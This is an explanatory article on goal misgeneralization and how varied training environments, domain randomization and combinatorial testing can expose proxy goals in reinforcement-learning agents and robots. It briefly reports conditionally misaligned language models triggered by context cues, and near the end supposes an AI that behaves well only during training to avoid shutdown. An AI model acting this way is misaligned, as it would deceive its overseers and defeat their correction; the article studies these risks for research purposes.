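An agent could also keep its first proxy and make an exception for the levels that penalize it. In CoinRun, it would go for the coin when it recognized a randomized level and otherwise run to the end. It would earn as much reward in training as an agent that always went for the coin. After training, it would run past a displaced coin in any level that looked ordinary.

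This is possible only if the agent can recognize randomized levels by something other than the coin's position. An agent that goes for the coin whenever it sees it away from the wall will still do so after training. Designers could accidentally introduce another cue. Another commenter on jbkjr and Langosco's post pointed out that the original CoinRun shows grey squares in the top left corner, while the Procgen version doesn't. If designers took ordinary levels from one version and randomized levels from the other, an agent could use the squares to tell them apart.

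Mixing the values of other factors makes the exception less profitable. Let r be the fraction of randomized levels that the agent recognizes. With a, c and q as before (the share of randomized levels, and the success rates of the coin-seeking and proxy policies in them), the agent loses on average

10 · a · (1 − r) · (c − q) points per level.

If every displaced coin appears in a desert level, r is 1 and the agent loses nothing by seeking coins only in deserts. If the generator chooses among four equally common backgrounds independently of the coin's position, r falls to one quarter. With the earlier illustrative figures, the agent then loses about 0.054 points per level, compared with 0.072 for an agent that never seeks the coin. It can avoid this loss by seeking coins against all four backgrounds, but then the background no longer affects its behavior.

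An agent may learn to go for the coin only in levels it recognizes as randomized, and to run right in the rest. This policy needs two behaviours and a way to choose between them, so it uses more of the network's capacity than always going for the coin, which works in every level. It seems most likely when the agent has already learned to run right and designers later add randomized levels that are easy to recognize. Testing the agent on more levels of the same kind would not reveal the problem, so the test has to move the coin in levels that otherwise look ordinary.

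Language models provide related evidence. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes. Twenty percent were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to general questions. But when the researchers changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned.

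In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 percent of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4 percent of GPT-4o's answers to the general questions were misaligned. When the model was told to format its answers as Python code, 25 percent were misaligned. The results show that a model can behave well on ordinary questions but badly in contexts that resemble its insecure-code training examples. They do not show how often reinforcement learning produces such conditional policies, because these models learned by imitating examples, not from reward.

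## How much diversity more correlated features require

Any feature that predicts reward in training could serve as a proxy, and a realistic environment may have thousands of them. In the simplest case, the number of training levels needed grows very slowly with the number of proxies. If each additional proxy required its own batch of levels, varied training would soon become impractical.

### Eliminating a list of proxies

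Suppose an agent could adopt any of k proxies, and each one fails in a share s of the training levels, meaning that an agent pursuing it would miss reward there. Suppose also that the generator draws each level independently, and that the agent permanently discards a proxy the first time it fails.

A proxy survives n levels with probability (1 − s)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−sn). The chance that at least one of the k proxies survives is therefore at most k · exp(−sn). To bring this chance down to d, the agent needs about

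n = ln(k/d) / s levels.

With s = 0.01 and d = 0.01, ten proxies need about 690 levels, a thousand need about 1,150 and a million need about 1,840. The growth is only logarithmic because every level tests all the proxies at once. At this value of s, another 230 levels cut the expected number of survivors to a tenth, however many there were. The formula holds even if the proxies don't fail independently. If they always failed in the same levels, they would disappear together after about 460 levels.

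The number of levels an agent needs depends far more on how rarely each proxy fails than on how many proxies there are, because only a level where a proxy fails can eliminate it. With ten proxies that each fail in one level in a hundred, the agent needs 690 levels, and this rises to 6,900 if each fails in one level in a thousand. A single proxy that fails in one level in ten thousand would require about 46,000.

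The number of levels needed grows logarithmically with the number of proxies only if adding proxies does not make each one fail less often. Suppose a designer sets aside 1 percent of levels for testing proxies and tests one proxy in each of those levels. With ten proxies, each fails in 0.1 percent of levels and the designer needs 6,900 levels. With a thousand proxies, the designer needs about 1.15 million. Randomizing many factors in the same level avoids this increase, but the agent may find it easier to recognize a level in which everything is unusual and treat it as an exception.

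### Proxies that combine features

A proxy can also combine features, as in "go to yellow things that are next to a wall". Learning theory handles such combinations by counting every rule that the agent might learn. Let H be the set of these rules, |H| their number, and e the failure rate that the designer will tolerate. According to a theorem in lecture notes from Princeton University, a rule that fits all its training examples has a failure rate above e with probability at most d, provided that the number of examples is at least

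(ln|H| + ln(1/d)) / e.

The proof is the same calculation as before, with |H| in place of k and e in place of s. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes the logarithm of |H| to searching through the whole set.

The table applies the formula to levels described by 20 or 100 yes-or-no features, with e and d both at 0.01. The count for combinations of any size, which comes from University of Wisconsin lecture slides, is 3ⁿ for n features because a rule can require each feature to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it.

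| Rules the agent might learn | Levels, 20 features | Levels, 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| One feature present or absent | 830 | 990 |
| Three features in a given combination | 1,370 | 1,870 |
| A combination of any size | 2,660 | 11,400 |
| Any function of all the features | 73 million | 9 × 10³¹ |

Ruling out combinations of a few features takes relatively few extra levels. With n features, there are at most (2n)ʳ combinations of r features, so when n is 100, each feature added to the combination increases the number of levels needed by at most 530.

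Arbitrary functions are different because they can work like lookup tables, with a separate entry for each combination of features. Twenty features have about a million combinations, and knowing the right answer for one doesn't help predict the others, so the agent has to encounter nearly all of them. If every combination were equally common, covering 99 percent would take about 4.8 million levels. The formula's 73 million is more than enough, but the true requirement is still millions of levels. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) makes the general point that when the set of hypotheses is too large, some will fit the data just by chance.

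Neural networks can represent a huge number of rules. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, for which the formula gives a requirement of about 2.2 billion levels. Yet agents in Procgen games learned to handle new levels after training on as few as several thousand. The formula treats all rules alike, whereas training favours some over others. That bias reduces the number of levels needed to become competent, but it doesn't necessarily favour the intended goal, since "run right" is a very simple rule.

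### Why gradient training needs more

Real agents do not discard a proxy after one failure. A learner that did would need roughly 460 levels to reject the corner in the corner maze that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, when 1 percent of levels had randomly placed cheese. The real agents trained for at least 1.5 million episodes, more than 3,000 times as many, and still went to the corner.

Gradient training can be very slow to remove a model's reliance on a false cue. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) analyses simple linear classifiers trained on data where the ideal solution gives the false cue no weight. Even then, the weight on the false cue relative to the weight on the genuine one may shrink only as fast as 1/ln t, where t is the training time. At that rate, an agent that had trained for 1,000 steps would have to reach a million steps to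 halve its relative reliance on the cue.

A false cue can also make the right one harder to learn. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a small network trained to tell whether two yes-or-no inputs differ. Neither input is useful alone, so the network has to combine them. When the data also contain a simpler feature that correlates with the answer, that feature competes with the genuine signal and eventually suppresses it. The paper proves that the simpler feature inevitably dominates when its correlation with the answer is as strong as possible.

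Training can also correct a network's mistakes without removing the proxy. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) finds that image classifiers that judge animals by their backgrounds can memorize the training pictures in which the background is misleading. Certain neurons strongly affect accuracy on those pictures but hardly affect it on the rest. An agent trained repeatedly on a small set of randomized levels might similarly memorize the levels in which its proxy is misleading.

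### A few environments with fixed correlations

The elimination count assumes that the generator redraws the misleading features for every level. But the data often come from a few environments, each with its own fixed correlations. For example, a medical classifier might train on scans from five hospitals, with the type of scanner related to the diagnosis differently in each. More scans from the same hospitals would not change those relationships.

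In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) prove that in such a setting the number of environments may have to grow in proportion to the number of misleading features. In their model, a classifier predicts a label of +1 or −1. Invariant features relate to the label in the same way in every environment, while environmental features relate to it differently in each one. All the features follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, and the classifier observes a linear mixture of them from which it could in principle recover each one. It is trained on unlimited examples from every environment, and each example is marked with the environment it came from.

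They analyse invariant risk minimization, a training method that looks for features that have the same best classifier in every environment. If there are more environments than environmental features, the method finds the predictor that uses only the invariant features, except in some degenerate cases. If there are no more environments than environmental features, and those features' average values are linearly independent across environments, another predictor satisfies the method's condition while relying on environmental features and making fewer errors in training.

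The proof works by mixing the environmental features into one that appears to be invariant. In environment i, let μᵢ be the list of the features' average values for the label +1, and let σᵢ² be their variance. The mixture needs a list of weights p such that

p · μᵢ = m · σᵢ² in every environment i,

with the same number m throughout. The best classifier then gives the mixture the same coefficient, 2m, everywhere. Each environment adds one equation and each feature adds one adjustable weight, so a solution exists as long as there are at least as many features as environments. In a new environment, the equation will generally not hold.

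Going from 1,000 to 2,000 misleading features requires 1,000 more environments in this model, while doubling the number of proxies in the easier elimination count adds only about 70 levels. A designer who can intervene has an advantage, because an environment that randomized all the environmental features independently of the label would have μᵢ = 0, which would force m to be zero and make the mixture useless for predicting the label.

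When the observation can be any nonlinear function of the features, having a large enough number of training environments is no longer sufficient. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features near the training environments and all the features elsewhere. With a thousand environmental features, it can differ from the ideal predictor on fewer than one training example in ten trillion. Far enough from the training environments, it behaves almost exactly like an ordinary classifier. If the environmental correlations are strongly reversed there, it gets nearly every answer wrong. To rule out such predictors, the training environments have to approximately cover the space of possible environments.

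The linear requirement depends partly on the training method. In *Iterative Feature Matching*, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) consider a variant of the model in which the spread of the misleading features also differs randomly between environments. Their algorithm keeps only combinations of features whose distribution matches across a small group of environments, then repeats the test with a new group. Each round removes a constant fraction of the misleading dimensions, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of misleading features. Ordinary training and invariant risk minimization still need a number of environments that grows linearly with the number of misleading features.

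Having more classes also reduces the number of environments needed. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) shows that a related method needs about d/k + 1 environments for d misleading dimensions and k classes, instead of d + 1. With 1,000 misleading dimensions and ten classes, this would be about 101 environments instead of 1,001.

### Measured returns to new environments

Recent experiments with language model agents also find that new environments are worth more than new data from old ones. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much agents improve as training becomes more varied in different ways. They define loss as −log p, where p is the success rate on held-out tasks, and fit the formula

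loss = L∞ + K · D^(−α),

where D is the amount of one kind of variety and L∞ is the loss that remains however much of it there is. The exponent α shows how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks. The last column of the table, calculated from the exponents, gives the factor by which D has to grow to halve that part of the loss.

| What increases | Exponent | Growth needed to halve the removable loss |
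|---|---|---|
| Worlds, such as software repositories, apps or websites | 0.44 | 5 times |
| Structure, such as the tools available or how they respond | 0.28 | 12 times |
| Attempts at the same tasks | 0.11 | 550 times |
| Content, from new random seeds in the same environment | 0.07 | 20,000 times |

The two largest factors are extrapolations, because the main experiments varied each quantity only by a factor of 32. The exponent for task variety was close to that for structure, but adding tasks barely helped when there were few environments. He and colleagues also compared agents trained with equal computation on 64 environments. Those trained on 8 variants of each of 8 worlds solved 26.1 percent of software tasks from new worlds, compared with 18.0 percent for those trained on 64 variants of one world.

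Other experiments find a similar pattern with diminishing returns. In *RLVE* (2025), adding environments improved results on 50 held-out ones, whereas more data alone was not enough, even though a single environment can generate unlimited data. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score across four sets of tasks rose from 18.4 to 38.5 percent as the number of training environments grew from zero to nearly 2,000, but the gains shrank after 500. *EnvFactory* (2026) also reports diminishing returns, because going from 50 to 75 environments helped more than going from 75 to 85. This is weaker evidence, since the first step added 25 environments and the second added only 10.

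All these experiments measured success, and none tested which goal the agents had learned. The closest evidence about goals still comes from the maze games, where researchers varied the share of levels that distinguished the true goal from a proxy, but not the number of proxies.

### A guarantee for randomized simulators

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, prove how well a policy trained in randomized simulators can do in the real world. They model the simulator as a set of M possible environments and assume that one of them is exactly the real world. Each training episode takes place in one of the M, drawn at random with equal probability. The gap is the difference between the best possible return in the real world and the return that the trained policy earns there. Over an episode of H steps, the gap is at most of the order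 of

D · √(M³ · H · log(MH)).

D is an upper limit on the average number of steps the fastest route takes from any situation to any other. If an episode becomes 100 times as long, the bound on the total gap grows only about tenfold, so the bound on the loss per step falls to about a tenth. Some loss is unavoidable, because for any policy there are sets of simulators in which the gap is at least of the order of √(DMH).

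The proof relies on strong assumptions. The policy needs memory to identify its environment during an episode. D must be limited, because otherwise an early mistake could be impossible to undo. Training must also find the policy with the highest average return over all the simulators. This last assumption excludes any proxy that reduces training reward even slightly, so the theorem does not address the case that Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyse, in which training stops at a nearly optimal policy.

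The theorem also suggests why adding simulators can hurt. Suppose some policy falls at most C points short of the best return in each simulator. The policy with the best average return also falls at most C points short on average, but its whole shortfall might be in one simulator. With M simulators, it could lose up to M · C points in that one, which might be the simulator that matches the real world.

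For an infinite set of simulators, Chen and colleagues replace M with one divided by the probability of drawing a simulator close to reality, and assume that the policy's return changes smoothly between similar simulators. If a designer doubles the ranges of ten independent factors and draws uniformly from them, the probability of landing near the real values of all ten falls by a factor of 1,024. The main part of the bound grows by the same factor. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) proposes using existing data from the real system to concentrate the sampling on plausible simulators.

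### What excess variation costs

When one policy has to work in many environments, the policy with the best average score can be a cautious compromise. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for walking fast on a dry floor but loses 30 for walking fast on ice, and earns 6 points for walking slowly on either. If a fifth of the training floors are icy, walking fast earns 2 points on average and walking slowly earns 6. A robot that can't tell the floors apart will learn to walk slowly, and will earn 4 points less per episode than it could if the real floor is always dry. A robot with a memory could test the floor with its first few steps, then choose its speed.

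The effect of randomization is easiest to analyse in linear quadratic control, a standard problem in which a system responds linearly to its controls and the aim is to keep the squares of its errors and control effort small. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows that with a well-chosen sampling distribution, the performance lost by not knowing the system exactly shrinks at the best possible rate as data accumulate. In the paper's comparison, robust control, which designs for every system that might be the real one, may be too conservative but performs better when data are scarce.

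If the systems differ too much, there may be no single controller that works for all of them. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) has to assume that at least one controller can stabilize every system in the training distribution, and notes that this assumption can hold when the systems are similar enough.

These results don't account for the size of the network or the difficulty of training it. The small CoinRun network, which performed worse than the deeper one even with unlimited levels, may have lacked the capacity to handle so much variety. Heavy variation can also make training difficult, as with the random image layers, or leave less practice on ordinary levels, as in Keys and Chests.

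### Outside the sampled distribution

The bound on the number of levels holds for any distribution of levels, but according to lecture notes from the University of Washington, it assumes that the examples used for training and for measuring errors come from the same distribution. If the coin is always at the end of the level, running right never fails in training, so s is zero and no number of levels eliminates it. An agent that runs right also satisfies any limit on e, because e counts only failures in levels like those it trained on.

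If a situation is rare in training but still occurs, a designer can compensate with more training levels. If no kind of level is more than w times as common after training as it was during training, the failure rate after training is at most w · e. For example, if 2 percent of training levels have a randomly placed coin and every later level does, w is 50, and a failure rate of 1 percent in training could become 50 percent. Keeping the later rate to 1 percent would require a training failure rate of 0.02 percent and, by the formula, about 50 times as many training levels. If training can never produce a situation, w has no finite value, and the bound does not rule out the agent failing every time.

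## Choosing what to vary when the proxies are unknown

CoinRun's designers now know that the agent may run for the end of the level, so they can include levels where that proxy fails. For a new task, designers have to decide what to vary before anyone has seen an agent go wrong.

### Features that never change in training

Shah and colleagues call a feature "fixed" if it does not change during training. Their imaginary scheduling assistant kept booking restaurants during a pandemic because it had trained in a world without one. A goal learned today could also depend on other fixed features, such as the absence of a world war, cheap clean water in developed countries, or the fact that quantum computers have not replaced ordinary ones.

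Designers overlook relevant features even in simple tasks. Shah and colleagues mention a skin lesion classifier that was more likely to label a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler. Another program was more likely to diagnose pneumonia in X-rays from hospitals with sicker patients.

Most fixed features are probably harmless, but nobody knows what proportion. Shah and colleagues suggest measuring it by varying fixed features at test time and counting how many cause goal misgeneralization. If one in a thousand did, designers could overlook quite a few with little risk, but if one in three did, overlooking even a few would be dangerous.

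No published study appears to report this fraction. Brown and Young come closest, but they varied only the colour and shape of the objects. Other demonstrations can't supply it because researchers usually pick features they expect to cause trouble. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this about many of their own examples. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) adds that some demonstrations rely on crude differences between training and testing, and so provide no evidence about more realistic settings.

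### Varying every parameter

The simplest strategy is to list the generator's parameters, give each a range, and draw them all independently for every episode. This requires no theory about which proxies an agent might learn. However, the list contains only what a programmer made adjustable. Shah and colleagues had to modify CoinRun before they could move the coin, so a designer who varied every parameter of the original game would have left the proxy intact.

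Randomizing many parameters also makes training harder. Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, cite evidence that the amount of experience an agent needs can grow exponentially with the number of randomized parameters. If the agent then fails in the real world, engineers have no clear way to find the cause, so they adjust the ranges by trial and error.

### Changing one factor at a time

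Designers can also train an agent first and then look for the factors that redirect it. They freeze its weights, run it in ordinary levels, and run it again in the same levels with one factor changed. If the agent still moves skilfully but heads for something else, rather than becoming clumsy, training should vary that factor.

Shah and colleagues tested an agent trained to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode. In training, a partner bot that knew the order often accompanied it. The agent got stuck when they flipped its view upside down. When they instead replaced the partner with one that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it closely and scored far worse than a random policy. The agent received its past rewards as an input, so it could in principle have detected that it was losing points. One proposed remedy is to train with a wider range of partners.

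The same test works on a language model that has learned a task from examples in its prompt. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of evaluating an expression. Each expression had exactly two unknown variables, and each example showed the model asking the user for their values. When the researchers then gave it 6 + 2 to evaluate, Gopher asked what 6 was.

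The tester still has to think of the right factor, and a redundant cue can hide a proxy, as it did in Alavi's image classifiers. The result can also depend on which levels the tester uses. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained with cheese in a 5-by-5 region at the top right of a maze. They ran the agent in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner separated, and it reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them. A tester who tried only a few of these mazes might have concluded that the agent had learned the intended goal.

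A statistical model using only three distances predicted with 82.4 percent accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which mattered even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps from one to the other. The agent apparently tended to go for cheese that looked close. A designer could therefore place the cheese far from the route to the corner in more of the training levels.

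### Looking inside the network

An attribution map, which shows how much each part of a picture contributed to a network's output, can reveal features that nobody had listed, such as the score display in Sonic. In 2020, researchers examined a CoinRun network whose estimated chance of success briefly rose from 95 to 98 percent when a curved yellow-brown shape in the background appeared next to a wall. The network had responded to the shape as if it were a coin, which suggests varying the background shapes.

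If a policy is simple enough, designers can read all of it. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains policies as decision trees. In one experiment, the goal was always in the top right corner of a grid and the lava never moved. The policy solved the task but had clearly not learned the general goal. The follow-up tests moved both the goal and the lava.

Large networks are harder to interpret. Mini and colleagues examined 128 channels halfway through the maze agent's network, each a grid of activity, and found 11 that tracked the cheese's position. To test this, they replaced the activity in those channels with activity from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 percent of 200 cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11 percent when it was in the same place. Changing a single number in one channel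 often sent the agent to a different part of the maze. But moving the cheese itself redirected the agent more effectively, so the network probably also tracked the cheese in ways the researchers had not found.

A designer who found these 11 channels and stopped there might have concluded that the agent was seeking cheese, even though it failed to reach the cheese in more than a quarter of the mazes. Inspection can add to the list of factors to vary, but it can't show that the list is complete. If the diversity hypothesis is correct, inspection also works worst on agents with the least varied training.

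### Letting an algorithm choose the settings

Active Domain Randomization, the method that Mehta and colleagues propose, searches for informative settings within ranges that the designer supplies. (The similarly named Automatic Domain Randomization, from *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), changes the ranges themselves as training progresses.) The designer also chooses a reference setting, such as the simulator's default. The method then repeats four steps:

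1. A group of samplers proposes new settings.
2. The agent trains in those settings and also runs, without training, in the reference setting.
3. Another network, the discriminator, learns to predict from a record of each run whether it came from a new setting or the reference one.
4. The samplers earn more reward when the discriminator can recognize the new settings, so they move towards settings where the agent behaves differently.

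As the agent learns to handle a setting, the difference shrinks and the samplers shift to other settings. Mehta and colleagues tested the method on a simulated moon lander, varying its engine strength between 8 and 20. The samplers sampled all strengths about equally for 650,000 steps, concentrated on strong engines until the agent had mastered them, and then turned to weak ones. Unlike an agent trained by uniform sampling, the resulting agent could land with weak engines. In an earlier attempt, the range started at 6, and the researchers had to correct it themselves because the samplers drifted towards engines too weak for a safe landing and the agent learned useless behaviour.

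The method cannot find a factor missing from the designer's list, and it may also overlook a proxy on the list. According to *Generating Automatic Curricula via Self-Supervised Active Domain Randomization* (2020), it searches for settings that are difficult for the current policy and measures difficulty by differences in behaviour. A CoinRun agent that runs right moves in much the same way wherever the coin is. If the discriminator received only the agent's movements, the samplers would neglect levels with displaced coins because those levels would seem uninformative. If it received the whole screen, it could detect a displaced coin, but just as easily a new sky colour.

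Minimax regret training handles this case better. Regret is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. An agent that runs past a displaced coin has high regret, so the method selects such levels for training even if nobody has identified the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training gets the agent's worst-case regret within ε of the minimum, its average return is within ε of the best under any distribution of the available levels. The basic theorem assumes the agent can observe everything about the level. It also covers only levels in the designer's space, so the guarantee doesn't apply to displaced coins if the generator can't move the coin.

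### Asking a language model for variations

Language models can suggest factors to vary that nobody has made into parameters. A designer could give a model the code for CoinRun, describe the intended goal, and ask what stays the same in every level. The model might find the code that places the coin at the end and write a version that moves it. Language models can also provide feedback for training, as in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024).

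By 2026, researchers had many systems for generating whole environments. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), divides them into those that express environments in symbolic rules, such as code, and those that simulate environments with a neural network. It finds that methods for checking whether environments are correct are well established, but research on evaluating their diversity is lacking.

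The variations a language model generates may share features that the designer did not think to change. A thousand generated office tasks could involve different companies and documents, yet all have honest colleagues and a reliable network. If the model also writes the reward, it may make mistakes in the unusual situations where the reward has to distinguish the goal from a proxy.

### Twenty factors in eight settings

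Once designers have a list of factors, they need to decide which combinations to use. Changing one factor at a time misses any problem that appears only when two change together, but testing every combination of 20 factors with two values each would take 1,048,576 configurations. Combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering, compromises by using a covering array, which is a set of configurations that includes every combination of values for every pair of factors or, for stronger coverage, for every group of some larger size.

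Eight settings are enough to include every combination of values for any two of 20 two-valued factors. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) gives the rule that n settings can cover at most C(n − 1, ⌈n/2⌉) factors, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and ⌈n/2⌉ is n/2 rounded up. Seven settings can cover only C(6, 4) = 15 factors, while eight can cover C(7, 4) = 35. A program in *Covering arrays* (Dwyer and Stevens, 2022) also produces an array of eight settings for 20 factors.

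Each factor in the array has two values, labeled 0 and 1. In the first setting, every factor is 0. Across the other seven, each factor is 1 exactly four times, and no two factors have the same pattern. Any two factors are both 0 in the first setting. They are also both 1 in at least one other setting, because two groups of four can't fit into seven settings without overlapping. Since their patterns differ but contain equal numbers of 1s, each factor is 1 in at least one setting where the other is 0.

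A smaller example shows what pairwise coverage can miss. These four CoinRun settings contain every pair of values for three factors.

| Coin | Background | Enemies |
|---|---|---|
| End | Forest | No |
| End | Desert | Yes |
| Middle | Forest | Yes |
| Middle | Desert | No |

These settings cover only four of the eight possible combinations of coin position, background and enemies. If an agent ignores the coin only when the coin is in the middle of a desert level with enemies, testing on these settings will not reveal the problem. They would also make a poor training set, because an agent could work out where the coin is from the background and enemies together.

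Covering every combination of values for any three factors takes 10 settings with five factors and 15 with twelve. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, most software failures involve one or two factors, but many require three or more, and nearly all involve no more than six. It is unknown whether proxies in neural networks follow the same pattern. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) notes that testers typically use covering arrays alongside methods such as random sampling, because a fault may depend on a combination of more factors than the array covers.

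Testers also have to reduce factors that vary continuously to a few values, as *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) explains. If the coin can be only at the end or exactly in the middle, every other position goes untested.

When levels take little time and compute to generate and run, random sampling covers combinations quickly. If a generator draws 20 two-valued factors independently, with both values equally likely, 40 levels have at least a 99 percent chance of containing every pair of values. About 1,230 levels have the same chance of containing every combination of values for any six factors. Covering arrays are therefore most useful when each setting takes substantial time or resources to try, such as a test on a real robot or a separate training run.

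For training, though, a combination has to occur often enough to influence the weights. A particular combination of six values appears in about 1.6 percent of random levels. In the corner maze, ordinary domain randomization corrected agents only once around 10 percent of levels were distinguishing.

### Factors without a parameter

Some fixed features don't appear in any description of a level. One is episode length, which determined whether agents in Monster Gridworld learned the intended goal.

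An agent's own skill can also matter. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more are standing. At first the agent was so bad at chopping that chopping faster always earned more reward, so its experience didn't distinguish chopping sustainably from chopping as fast as possible. When it became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees couldn't grow back once all were gone, the agent drove them extinct. The game has no parameter for skill, but designers could have exposed the problem earlier by starting some runs with only a few trees.

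The simulator is another fixed feature. Designers can randomize the amount of friction, but every level still uses the same formula to calculate its effects. Mehta and colleagues note that policies may exploit such details and then fail on a real robot. To vary the formula, designers would have to rewrite the simulator or add a second one.

The hardest feature to vary is whether the agent is in training. Shah and colleagues imagine a highly capable AI system that has an undesired goal and knows that its developers may shut it down if it behaves badly. It would behave as intended in every training level, so no choice of levels would make it earn less reward than a system with the intended goal. Designers can vary the clues that the agent is in training, for instance by making training tasks look more like real work, but any episode that changes the agent's weights is still part of its training.

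## Randomized simulators for real robots

Robotics has tested domain randomization longer than any other field. Even a careful simulator misses details of the real machine, such as slack in the gears and delays in the controls. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) sent the same target movements to a real arm and a simulated one, and the joints of the two arms followed clearly different paths.

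Engineers have two main ways to deal with differences between a simulator and a real robot. In system identification, they measure the robot and adjust the simulator until it behaves the same way. In domain randomization, they vary the simulator's parameters within chosen ranges. This works if the real robot resembles one of the simulated variations, but *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees that the robot lies within those ranges.

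### Random textures, then random physics

Tobin and colleagues trained a network to locate objects on a table, and it needed many random textures. With 10,000 training images, its accuracy on real photographs fell sharply if those images drew on fewer than 1,000 different sets of textures and lighting. But with 1,000 sets, 1,000 images worked about as well as 10,000. Training with other objects on the table also helped. When test photographs included such distractors, the error was 1.8 centimetres for the full method and 7.2 centimetres for a network trained without them.

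Randomizing every object's texture removed colour as a cue, so the network had to find its target by shape and size. It could locate an object placed close to others of the same colour. The network only output positions, and separate planning software moved the robot's arm, which picked up the target in 38 of 40 attempts.

Peng and colleagues randomized the physics instead, varying 95 parameters. Their policy controlled an arm that pushed a puck to a target on a tabletop. The mass of each part of the arm ranged from a quarter to four times its default value, and the damping of each joint from a fifth to 20 times. They also varied the puck's friction, the delay between actions and the noise in the sensors. The table shows how often each policy succeeded on the real arm.

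| Policy | Success rate | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| With memory, everything randomized | 89% | 28 |
| With memory, arm masses fixed | 64% | 22 |
| With memory, puck friction fixed | 48% | 27 |
| With memory, time between actions fixed | 29% | 17 |
| With memory, no sensor noise | 25% | 12 |
| No memory, everything randomized | 67% | 12 |
| No memory, nothing randomized | 0% | 10 |

The last two rows show the effect of randomization alone, 67 percent against zero. The 89 percent policy also had a memory, so its result reflects more than randomization. Delay and sensor noise mattered more than the masses of the arm's parts. The best policy still succeeded 91 percent of the time when Peng and colleagues attached a packet of chips to the underside of the puck, a change outside its training.

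### Automatic Domain Randomization

Peng and colleagues set their ranges manually, and so did OpenAI for a robot hand that turned a block to one requested orientation after another. According to *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), the hand reached a median of 13 orientations in a row when training included every randomization, and 0 when it included none. But when OpenAI ran the same policy a year later, after changing the hardware, the average fell from 18.8 orientations to 4.0.

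For a harder task, solving a Rubik's cube with one hand, OpenAI developed Automatic Domain Randomization (ADR), which sets the ranges itself. Each parameter has a lower and an upper limit. Both start at the same value, taken from measurements of the real robot where possible, so training begins in a single environment. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a parameter at random, and set it exactly to its lower or upper limit. Draw all the other parameters from their current ranges.
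2. Run the policy in that environment and record how many goals it achieves.
3. After enough runs at the same limit, average the results and clear the record.
4. If the average is at or above a high threshold, move the limit outwards by a fixed step. If it is at or below a low threshold, move the limit inwards. Otherwise leave it alone.

Between these tests, the policy trains in environments drawn from the current ranges. By the end of training, simulated gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, and the cube's width from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres. Widening the ranges gradually also made training faster. On the block task, policies trained from scratch with fixed ranges took longer to learn when those ranges were wider.

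A standard program worked out how to solve the cube, and the policy controlling the hand only had to carry out each move, either turning the top face or flipping the whole cube. OpenAI gave each policy ten attempts at a sequence of 43 moves, equivalent to solving a thoroughly scrambled cube.

| Training | Average moves completed | Completed at least half | Completed all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual ranges, two weeks | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
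| ADR, two weeks | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, several months | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| ADR, several months, widest ranges | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Same policy, cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

In the first four rows, sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces. In the last row, the system estimated those angles from camera images.

Only the first two rows are a fair comparison of ADR with manual ranges, because those policies trained for the same time with the same computing power. ADR doubled the average, but neither policy got halfway through the sequence. The successful policies had both wider ranges and much more training, so the table does not show how much each contributed.

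The block task gives stronger evidence. After equal training, the ADR policy averaged 13.3 orientations in a row on the real hand, while the policy trained with manual ranges averaged 2.7. In simulation, the manual policy did slightly better, averaging 42.5 to the ADR policy's 40.5. But OpenAI had not retuned the manual ranges for the new hardware, so the experiment mainly shows that ADR saves engineers that work. OpenAI also credits the network's memory, which let it adjust to the real hand during an attempt.

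### Measuring the robot first

*Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020) provided evidence that some robots did not need randomized physics. It reported transferring walking policies from simulation to a real four-legged Laikago robot without randomizing the physics, and recommended randomizing only where tests between simulators showed a need.

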